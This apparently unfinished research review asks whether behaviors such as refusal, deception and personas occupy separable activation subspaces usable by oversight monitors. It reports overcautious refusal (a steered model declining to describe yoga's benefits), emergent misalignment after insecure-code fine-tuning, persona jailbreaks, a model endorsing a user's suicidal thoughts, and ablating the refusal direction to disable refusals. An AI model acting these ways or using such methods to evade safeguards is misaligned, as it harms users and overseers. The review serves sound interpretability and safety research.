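# Do a language model's behavioral modes occupy separable subspaces, and can oversight use them?

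## What would it mean for a behavioral mode to have its own subspace?

A behavioral mode is a recognizable way a language model behaves over a response or a conversation. A model may refuse a request or comply, tell the truth or deceive, give a frank opinion or flatter the user, and speak as the helpful assistant its developer trained or as another character. People usually identify these modes by reading what the model writes. Researchers can also inspect the numbers the model computes to produce each word, and many have searched those numbers for a separate region, or subspace, that corresponds to each mode.

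If behavioral modes have separate subspaces, a monitor could track them while the model runs and flag a deceptive answer that reads like an honest one. Whether they do depends on what "separate" means. A classifier may distinguish two modes almost perfectly even though their subspaces mostly overlap. Intervening on one mode may also change another, even if their subspaces are orthogonal.

Modes can also occur together. A model playing a pirate can refuse a request, and a flattering answer can be a lie. So anyone who claims that a mode has its own subspace must say which other behavior the mode is separate from, and on which prompts.

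### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the model in turn computes something from this list and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers per token.

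Those 5,120 numbers can serve as coordinates, which makes every activation a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A direction is a line through that space along which some property is supposed to grow or shrink. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. For example, two directions span a plane, and three span a three-dimensional space.

The simplest way to find a mode's direction is to compare average activations. For refusal, researchers average the activations from prompts the model should refuse, do the same for harmless prompts, and take the difference between the two averages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to find a refusal direction, which it then applies in two ways. In what follows, x is an activation and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1.

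- Steering adds the direction: x becomes x + αr, where the number α sets the strength.
- Projecting out removes it: x becomes x − (x·r)r, where the dot product x·r measures how far x extends along r.

If refusing a request for pirated books shifts the activations one way and refusing a request for a weapon shifts them somewhat differently, a single difference of averages blurs the two shifts together. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps more of the structure. It finds the line along which a cloud of points varies most, then the line at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on for as many lines as the researcher wants. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, present each of many requests twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. For each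 request, they subtract one activation from the other, then keep the two leading components of the differences. These differences also include the effects of anything else that changes between the two instructions, such as their wording.

Sharma and colleagues subtract the average difference before they run PCA, so their components describe how the contrasts vary around that average, which may itself lie partly outside the resulting plane. Without the subtraction, the leading component tends to lie close to the average difference. The term "refusal subspace" can therefore refer to different planes in different papers, depending on whether this step was included.

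A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its weights also form a direction, but often a different one from the difference of averages, because training rewards any pattern that helps predict the labels. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give the example of a probe for French text, which can learn to detect gender as well as language if the French examples are disproportionately about men.

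### The linear representation hypothesis

The expectation that behaviors correspond to directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in their internal spaces. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's prominence to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that the step from "king" to "queen" between word vectors is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Elhage and colleagues popularized the general form of the hypothesis in 2022.

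The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. Some models place the days of the week on a circle, for example. The weak form says only that some features are directions, and no counterexample can refute it because it doesn't specify which ones. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim. One of their examples shows why the definition of the feature matters. Nanda and colleagues probed a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. If a probe for deception fails, it might likewise be because the researchers defined the category wrongly.

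Park and colleagues distinguish three readings of the hypothesis. The first is that all pairs of examples that differ only in a concept differ along a common line. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. Their concepts are things like gender and the language of a text, which a single word can reveal. A behavioral mode is less precisely defined and lasts longer, so applying the hypothesis to modes needs its own evidence.

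### Readable, geometrically distinct, causally independent

These readings correspond roughly to three senses of "separate." A mode is *readable* when a classifier can tell it from other modes on new examples. Two modes are *geometrically distinct* when the angles between their subspaces show little overlap. They are *causally independent* when editing the activations to change one mode leaves the other mode's behavior unchanged.

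A probe can tell two modes apart even when they shift activations in nearly the same direction. Suppose activations had three dimensions and, starting from the same neutral point, mode A shifted them by (1, 0.2, 0) and mode B by (1, −0.2, 0). The sign of the second coordinate distinguishes the modes, so a probe that uses only that coordinate makes no mistakes.

The two shifts nevertheless point in almost the same direction. Their dot product is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and each has squared length 1.04, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.96/1.04 ≈ 0.92, an angle of about 23 degrees. Projecting A's direction out of B leaves roughly (0.08, −0.38, 0) and removes about 85% of B's squared length, a fraction equal to the cosine squared.

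The effect on behavior B then depends on how the later layers use the activation. If they produce B from the first coordinate, which has fallen from 1 to 0.08, B nearly vanishes. If they use the second coordinate, which has moved from −0.2 to −0.38, the edit aimed at A makes B stronger. The geometry shows where side effects could arise, but we can't tell from it alone whether they do.

The probe's direction, the second coordinate, accounts for less than 4% of each shift's squared length. Setting that coordinate to zero makes A and B identical, so the probe can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

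Real activations scatter around their averages, so real monitors make errors. Let A be the mode that a monitor should catch and B the harmless one, and let the second coordinate vary randomly around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Three numbers describe the monitor's performance:

- AUROC is the chance that a random example of A scores above a random example of B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. Here it is 0.92.
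- Recall is the share of A cases that the monitor flags. With the threshold at zero, it is 84%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. At the same threshold it is 16%.

A monitor that flags one harmless response in six would be useless in most deployments. Raising the threshold until it flags only 1% of harmless responses cuts recall to 37%. The AUROC stays at 0.92 because it measures how well the monitor ranks cases, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

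### Measuring overlap

For two single directions the cosine is enough. For two subspaces of k dimensions each, researchers use principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The next is the smallest angle among lines at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on until there are k angles, θ₁ to θₖ. The overlap is the average of their squared cosines:

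overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The overlap is the average share of squared length that vectors from one subspace keep when projected onto the other. It is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when every line in one is at right angles to every line in the other. In the toy case, k is 1 and the overlap is 0.85.

An overlap figure means little without its chance value, which is k/d for random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of image generators, gives this value for the same measure. A random vector of length 1 spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all d dimensions, so any fixed set of k dimensions captures k/d of it. For the four-dimensional subspaces that Nadaf extracts from a 5,120-dimensional residual stream, chance is 4/5120, or about 0.00078.

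Because chance overlap is so low, an overlap can be far above chance and still be small. An overlap of 0.05 would be 64 times chance, which is strong evidence that the two subspaces share something, even though about 95% of each would lie outside the other. Papers that report only the overlap or only its ratio to chance leave out information needed to interpret the result.

Finding that two modes have nearly orthogonal subspaces is not surprising, because unrelated subspaces are nearly orthogonal by default. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average principal angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions. Sampling error can also make directions look more separate than they are. Suppose it adds to each estimated direction a random component as long as the true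 shift. Two such errors are almost orthogonal to each other, so two independent estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of only about 0.5. A researcher could therefore mistake a lack of data for a difference between modes. Sharma and colleagues guard against this by resampling their examples and checking that the subspaces remain stable. Some overlap is unavoidable, however, if a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

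A deeper difficulty is that a model's outputs do not determine the angles between directions in its activation space, as Park and colleagues prove for the final layer. One can stretch or skew that space, adjust the weights that turn activations into words to compensate, and get exactly the same output probabilities. In the toy case, stretching the second coordinate fivefold turns the shifts into (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the cosine drops from 0.92 to zero. A linear probe can still read the modes equally well by dividing its weight on that coordinate by five, even though their geometric distinctness has changed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalizes the point by treating the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

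Park and colleagues propose a different measure of angle, under which two concepts are at right angles whenever they can vary independently, as gender and language can. They estimate it from the statistics of the model's output vocabulary. Lee and colleagues point out that the supporting theory covers only the last layer, whereas probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Nadaf uses ordinary angles, as do Sharma and colleagues. This is reasonable as long as the resulting figure isn't treated as a fact about the model that holds regardless of the coordinates used.

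### Why perfect separation is cheap

Readability can mislead because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any small set of points into almost any two groups. The information theorist Thomas Cover published the exact number of such splits in 1965, and Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

Take N points in d dimensions, with no accidental alignments among them. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points yes or no. Let S(N, d) be the number of labelings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate without error. Now add a point. Each separable labeling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one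 dimension, so S(N, d−1) labelings gain a second version. Hence S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1), and working this back to a single point gives

S(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

Four points in a plane have 16 possible labelings, of which 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 are separable. For N points in d dimensions, all labelings are separable when N is no larger than d, and exactly half are when N is 2d. With 5,120 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit any labels on 5,120 examples, even ones from coin flips, and has an even chance of fitting coin-flip labels on 10,240. Datasets of behavior are often far smaller. For example, Sharma and colleagues use 100 requests per category of refusal.

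A perfect fit on the training examples thus carries almost no information. In an earlier technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) also worked out what such a fit implies for the next example. When there are no more training points than dimensions, some boundaries that fit them all classify the new point as a yes and others classify it as a no. Cover's calculation assumes random labels and ignores any natural clustering of the categories. Real behaviors may well cluster, which would explain why probes often work on new data, but we can only confirm that a particular probe does by testing it on new data.

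A probe should at least be tested on held-out examples, but the results can still mislead. If every deceptive example in a dataset follows an instruction to lie, a probe can score perfectly on new examples by detecting the instruction. A probe may also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this capacity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The activations cannot encode these arbitrary labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label.

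| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang computed these accuracies on sentences outside the training set, so held-out data alone would not have exposed the problem. The neural network scores marginally higher on the real task, but it learns random labels nearly as well. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer had higher linear-probe accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

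Random labels expose memorization, but a probe that detects an instruction to lie rather than lying itself would still pass the test easily. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore seems too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question. A better control targets the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning recover the answer when researchers patch them in. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

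Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a successful probe as support for one of the weaker claims about a feature. A stronger claim requires changing the feature and measuring what the model then does. Interventions also need a baseline, because any edit to the activations might disturb behavior. Sharma and colleagues repeated their projections with random planes in three models and found effects 147 to 319 times smaller than with the learned planes.

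The ratio overstates how hard that baseline is to beat. A random plane in a space of about 4,000 dimensions contains around 0.05% of a typical activation's squared length, so projecting it out hardly changes the activation, whereas a learned plane probably contains much more. A stricter test would make the learned and random changes equal in size. Nadaf does this when adding vectors to the activations, comparing the learned vector with a random one of the same length.

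## Do personas have a region of their own?

A persona is the broadest behavioral mode. It comes with a tone, opinions, a history and limits on what it will do, so a model that switches personas may also change whether it refuses or tells the truth. Researchers first looked for directions that match single character traits, then mapped hundreds of whole personas at once.

### From a trait to a direction

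*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) presents an automated pipeline that starts from a written description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (to state invented facts). The pipeline computes the difference between the model's average activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't, as researchers do for refusal.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how adding such a vector to a model's activations produces the trait. System prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), examples within the conversation and training data can all strengthen or weaken the same vector. A developer can therefore use it to detect whether fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) has changed the model's character.

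Persona vectors can be broken down into finer features, however. The one for evil, for example, breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Directions for a handful of traits also don't show how whole characters are positioned relative to one another.

### A map of 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 responses. A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers dropped the responses that didn't play the role and averaged the middle-layer residual stream over every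 token of the rest. They computed separate vectors for full and partial performances of each role, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

Depending on the model, only 4 to 19 principal components explained 70% of the variance in these vectors, even though the space has thousands of dimensions. But each vector is an average over hundreds of answers, which removes most of what varies from question to question. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies, and a monitor reading a single reply has to work despite that variation.

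The first component looks much the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants sit at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The roles' positions along it have a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. The models agree less on later components, and by the third, Gemma's ordering of the roles is nearly unrelated to those of the other two.

The default Assistant, the character that developers train the model to play, lies near one end of the first component and in the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore define an Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all fully played roles. At the middle layer, this axis has a cosine above 0.71 with the first component in every model. The biggest difference among characters is therefore largely how much they resemble the Assistant.

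Steering a model along the axis also changes its behavior. Without steering, Qwen in the role of a debugger says it is a language model named Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduces itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering further makes the models mystical and theatrical. Steering toward the Assistant makes persona-based jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety training by assigning it a harmful persona, less effective. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeed 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question asked without a jailbreak.

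Much of this structure appears to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's role-play responses through its base version, which has only learned to predict text, and found nearly identical components. Steering base models toward the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a spiritual purpose.

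### Drift over a conversation

If the Assistant has a position, a monitor can track it. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models being tested stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing help. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

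A model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message, rather than on a slow accumulation over the conversation. A numerical summary of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Much of the drift may therefore come from conversations becoming more emotional or strange. Drift can also be reversed. In one test, Qwen played an insider-trading broker and answered several unethical questions. After the user asked for some ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant range, and it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns.

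The reassuring result for coding may not extend to long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations and found substantial persona drift in some of them during long agentic coding, where the model uses tools over many steps. The drift appeared mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves. The benchmark scores behavior, not activations, so it doesn't contradict the readings on the axis, but those readings came from 15 turns of coding help, which is a milder test.

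Lu and colleagues tested whether Qwen's position on the Assistant axis predicts harmful answers. They assigned the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second, pairing 2,750 openings with 440 questions. The position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining roughly 15% to 27% of the variance. Harmful answers rarely followed replies near the Assistant end. At the far end, whether harmful answers followed depended on the character. The angel and the demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, so a monitor that used only this axis would flag both, even though the demon gave more harmful answers.

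### Capping the axis

Constant steering toward the Assistant could damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues use a conditional version, activation capping. Let v be the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ a threshold. At each chosen layer,

x becomes x − min(x·v − τ, 0) v

If the activation extends at least τ along the axis, the minimum is zero and the formula leaves the activation unchanged. If τ is 5 and the activation extends only 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which raises the activation's extent along the axis to 5. Capping a single layer had little effect, and the best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

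These settings reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss across four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary.) In one conversation without capping, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama, which eventually endorsed the user's suicidal thoughts. On a rerun with capping, Llama recognized the distress and encouraged the user to seek out other people.

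The 60% cut in successful jailbreaks is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the settings by their performance on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks. Given the original success rates, even a 60% cut would leave between a quarter and a third of the jailbreaks working. The best threshold was also near the average position of normal Assistant replies, so capping probably shifts many harmless replies slightly too. None of the four benchmarks tests how well the model plays a character when a user wants one, which is the ability most obviously at risk.

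Lu and colleagues also note that they tested no frontier or reasoning models, and that a single line is probably too simple to describe the Assistant.

### Why one bad lesson can change a whole character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues could explain why such a map would exist before a language model becomes an assistant. In this account, a language model must learn to simulate many characters to predict text written by and about people. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) traces the idea to earlier accounts of language models as simulators that can play any role.

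The persona selection model predicts that fine-tuning on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. This would account for emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, as the persona selection model would predict, because writing vulnerabilities for a class doesn't suggest malice the way slipping them into a customer's program probably does.

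OpenAI researchers found early evidence of such a character inside GPT-4o, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that rewrites each activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The autoencoder is trained to make the sum closely reproduce the activation while keeping almost all of the weights a₁ to aₘ, which can't be negative, at zero for any one token. The dictionary can hold many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so it may be able to separate features that a model stores in superposition. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They look at the texts where a given direction has the largest weight, guess what it represents, and test the guess by steering.

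Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million directions, or features, on GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared the weights before and after harmful fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 features that had grown most, and steered the model with each. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

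Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, and they produced different kinds of bad behavior. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire feature did produce factual errors. The "misaligned persona" in GPT-4o was therefore a group of related but distinct directions, more similar to one another than random features are.

The toxic persona feature also gave early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas the researchers' behavioral test found misaligned answers only once bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. That is encouraging, although the researchers already knew which behavior they were looking for when they selected the feature.

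### Removing the persona subspace

A feature found by comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning could be a product of that fine-tuning. Nadaf avoids this by extracting a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processes the same response twice, once with a system prompt that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that presents the speaker as careful. Since the response is identical, the difference in activations reflects how the prompt describes the speaker. Nadaf collects these differences in four domains, including code and sports, and keeps the four leading directions in each.

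The four subspaces have an average overlap of 0.513, or 657 times chance, and lie at angles of around 45 degrees to one another. So recklessness in code and recklessness in sports overlap substantially, but a large part of each is distinct.

To test whether this shared part is just a style of writing, Nadaf built comparison subspaces from contrasts in style, such as formal against casual. Style was even more consistent across domains, with an overlap of 0.801. Comparing the eight-dimensional cores that summarize what the domains share is more informative, and it shows that persona and style are mostly distinct but clearly related. The persona core overlaps the style core at 0.182, so about 82% of it lies outside the style core. That overlap is still more than 100 times the roughly 0.0016 expected by chance for two such cores.

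Nadaf then intervened on the subspace in several ways.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Project it out of the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Project it out of the weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without the projection |
| Project it out of the activations after fine-tuning | 36% fewer | No reduction with a random subspace |
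| Add it to the original model | 0.0% → 45.4% at the strongest usable dose | No misalignment with a random vector |

The first and last rows are strong evidence that the subspace is involved in misalignment. The third suggests that repairing a model after training is harder. Broad misalignment didn't form without the subspace, but once it had formed, only about a third of it depended on the subspace when the model answered. Editing the weights of a finished model worked no better. After one such edit, Nadaf extracted the subspace again and found about 97% of it back inside the region the edit had cleared.

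The subspace has a cosine of 0.565 with the model's Assistant direction, but the projection does not seem to work simply by keeping the model close to the Assistant. When Nadaf removed the shared component and repeated the experiment, misalignment was still 0.0%. This fits the case of the angel and the demon, where distance from the Assistant also did not track harmfulness.

However, the projection had the serious side effect of eliminating the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The score for giving the trained bad advice fell from 0.902 to zero. This is expected if giving reckless advice in one domain is itself an expression of a reckless character, in which case no intervention on the character could preserve the narrow behavior. The score is also a poor test because Nadaf derives it from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes every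 answer look more aligned will automatically lower it.

A different experiment gives better evidence of entanglement. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the model's weights along a related set of directions. This slightly reduced its preference for misaligned answers, but it also cut the model's score for portraying a bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50. Applying the same constraint to random directions left that ability intact. Preventing a model from becoming misaligned may therefore also make it worse at writing villains.

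All of these measurements come from one model, and the random subspace matched the persona subspace in number of dimensions but not in how much of the activation it removed. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who ran the same projection at two other model sizes and also saw misalignment fall. But when they suppressed the same persona direction by steering a 7B model away from it during fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, possibly because the model learned to counteract the steering.

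These experiments give mixed support to the persona selection model. As it predicts, the first training step on insecure code pushed Nadaf's model toward misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on the same code with an educational framing. But a step on harmless chat pushed it further than either. When the finished models answered questions freely, those trained on the educational version were misaligned at least as often as those trained on the insecure version (4.5% to 8.0% of answers, against 1.8% to 5.2%). So at this scale, Nadaf did not reproduce the well-known finding that insecure code causes more misalignment than the educational version.

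Harmful fine-tuning may also do more than move the Assistant to a worse position among the personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 persona prompts and used the participation ratio to measure how many directions accounted for the variation among them. The ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal component. It equals 10 if ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, and 1 if a single component has all the variance. Shifting every persona by the same amount in the same direction doesn't change it.

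In the final layer, insecure-code training reduced the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than secure-code training did. A simple shift toward a villain can't explain that. The effect is small and comes from one training run per condition, and the difference averaged over all 94 layers was half a percentage point. Still, it suggests that a map of a model's personas may become inaccurate after further training.

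### Curved surfaces and shared parts

So far this report has described only flat geometry, meaning directions and the subspaces built from them. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) lists several signs that this is too simple. Directions for different traits are not independent, some traits are harder to steer than others, and adding several trait vectors together often doesn't produce the intended character.

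Xu and colleagues propose that personas lie on a curved surface inside activation space. A straight line between two cities passes through the ground, and the midpoint of a straight line between two personas may likewise correspond to no coherent character. To measure distance along the surface, they link each of about 2,000 personas to its nearest neighbors and add up the lengths of the steps in the shortest chain between two of them. A step counts as longer if it goes in a direction in which personas rarely vary.

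Tests of the idea used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Given a persona and two others, one that behaves similarly and one that behaves very differently, a distance measure should rank the similar one as closer. In Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance did this 62.1% of the time and distance along the surface did it 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other two models, distance along the surface was more accurate by 5.1 and 5.5 percentage points. Human raters also found dialogue more natural when steering followed the surface (3.82 out of 5) than when it followed a straight line (3.41).

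The gain is real, but not all of it comes from curvature. Rescaling the directions by how much personas vary along them, without any curvature, raises Llama's figure to 64.3%. A linear account can accommodate this rescaling, which only changes the coordinates. All the figures are low, given that Xu and colleagues deliberately made the comparisons easy by requiring the dissimilar persona to be at least three times as far away in behavior as the similar one. A measure that captured persona well should get nearly all these comparisons right. The location of a persona's average activation seems to predict only part of its behavior, whether we treat the space as flat or curved.

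The surface has an estimated 15 to 23 dimensions, but capturing 99% of the variance takes a flat space of 200 to 500. The Assistant Axis study found 4 to 19 components, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because that study used a 70% threshold. Personas can fairly be called "low-dimensional" only if one specifies how much of the variation one is willing to lose.

A single persona may need several directions too. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) trains a linear probe to tell prompts with a persona instruction from prompts without one, projects out the probe's direction, and repeats the process until a new probe does no better than chance. The removed directions together are treated as the persona's subspace. Shrinking the part of the activation inside this subspace significantly weakened five of six personas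 in Llama3-8B-Instruct, including a heavy user of emojis and a frustrated speaker. For most of these five, it worked better than using a single direction computed as a difference of averages. Refusal, the sixth persona, responded more to the single direction. However, the probes read the tokens of the prompt, including the persona instruction. Removing everything they detect might therefore amount to deleting the instruction, which would weaken a persona whether or not the model has a dedicated region for it.

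*"Many Are My Names"* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study what makes up a persona, which these geometric measurements don't show. The researchers had Gemma-3-4B respond to emotional messages as the Assistant and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog. In a third setting, the model wrote stories about characters without playing one itself. The researchers kept the features that distinguished the settings and had a consistent effect when used for steering, which left 108 in an early layer, 225 in a middle layer and 196 in a late layer.

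The Assistant shared many of these features with the roles but very few with characters in stories. At the middle layer, 44 features were present in both the Assistant and role-play, and 7 in both the Assistant and stories. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the Assistant and from each of the four characters, including the dog. An early-layer feature for being an artificial system was active in 47% to 98.9% of responses, depending on the character.

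The features a model adds set a role apart. Some are specific to the character, such as features for teaching or heavy machinery, and these become more prominent in later layers. Others are common to role-play and storytelling. Danilov and colleagues describe two features that together help switch the model from speaking as a detached assistant to speaking from inside a character, a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. One of the two was active in 4.3% of Assistant responses, 45% of responses from the character Jane, and at least 97.5% of those from the other three characters. When users expressed stress, its rate in the Assistant rose to 23%, and the replies sometimes became theatrical. This could be drift along the Assistant Axis, seen at a finer scale. In Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers used as a check, the state built up over several turns, while Gemma entered it at once.

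Four characters in a small model are limited evidence for a general theory, and a short instruction such as "You are a dog" may produce a less complete persona than an elaborate jailbreak would. Still, the finding suggests why subspaces for different personas overlap so much. On this account, a role is the Assistant with some features added and others turned down, so two roles share most of the Assistant's features.

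### In which sense are personas separable?

Personas can be read from a model's activations, and the evidence is strongest for averages over many responses. Researchers can locate a character relative to others from a few hundred responses, or tell a misaligned model from an aligned one by a single feature. Identifying the persona in a single reply is harder because most of the variation in the reply's activations is unrelated to persona. None of these studies reports how many harmless replies a persona monitor would flag.

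Personas only partly have a region of their own. Persona as a whole occupies directions mostly outside those for style and topic. But individual characters share components with the Assistant and with each other, so they don't have separate regions, and their boundaries may be curved.

The evidence for causal independence is weakest. Capping appears to hold a model near the Assistant persona without hurting its mathematics or general knowledge. But it also changes which requests the model will answer, and in Nadaf's experiments, the interventions that reduced misalignment also impaired other capabilities. Persona readings are therefore most useful for oversight as a sign that a model has left its usual character. A monitor needs a second measurement to tell whether the new character is benign or harmful.

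## Is refusal one direction or several?

Refusal looks simpler than a persona. A model either answers a request or declines it, usually in a few stock phrases. In 2024, researchers found a single direction that controlled refusal in every model they tested. Later work found more such directions, and also found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to decline it. (Refusal also depends on persona, as *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) argues.)

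### The single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then kept the difference that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

Projecting the direction out of a model's activations tests whether refusal depends on it, because a model with another route to refusal would keep refusing. Adding the direction while the model processes harmless requests tests whether it is enough to cause refusal, since a mere by-product of refusal would not cause it. All 13 models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions when the direction was removed, and refused harmless ones when it was added. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits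 of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction had few side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics models refuse to discuss.

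Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They also warn that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Models mostly refuse harmful requests, so comparing harmful and harmless prompts can't distinguish between these possibilities. The two-sided test also doesn't rule out other directions that would pass it.

### From a line to a cone

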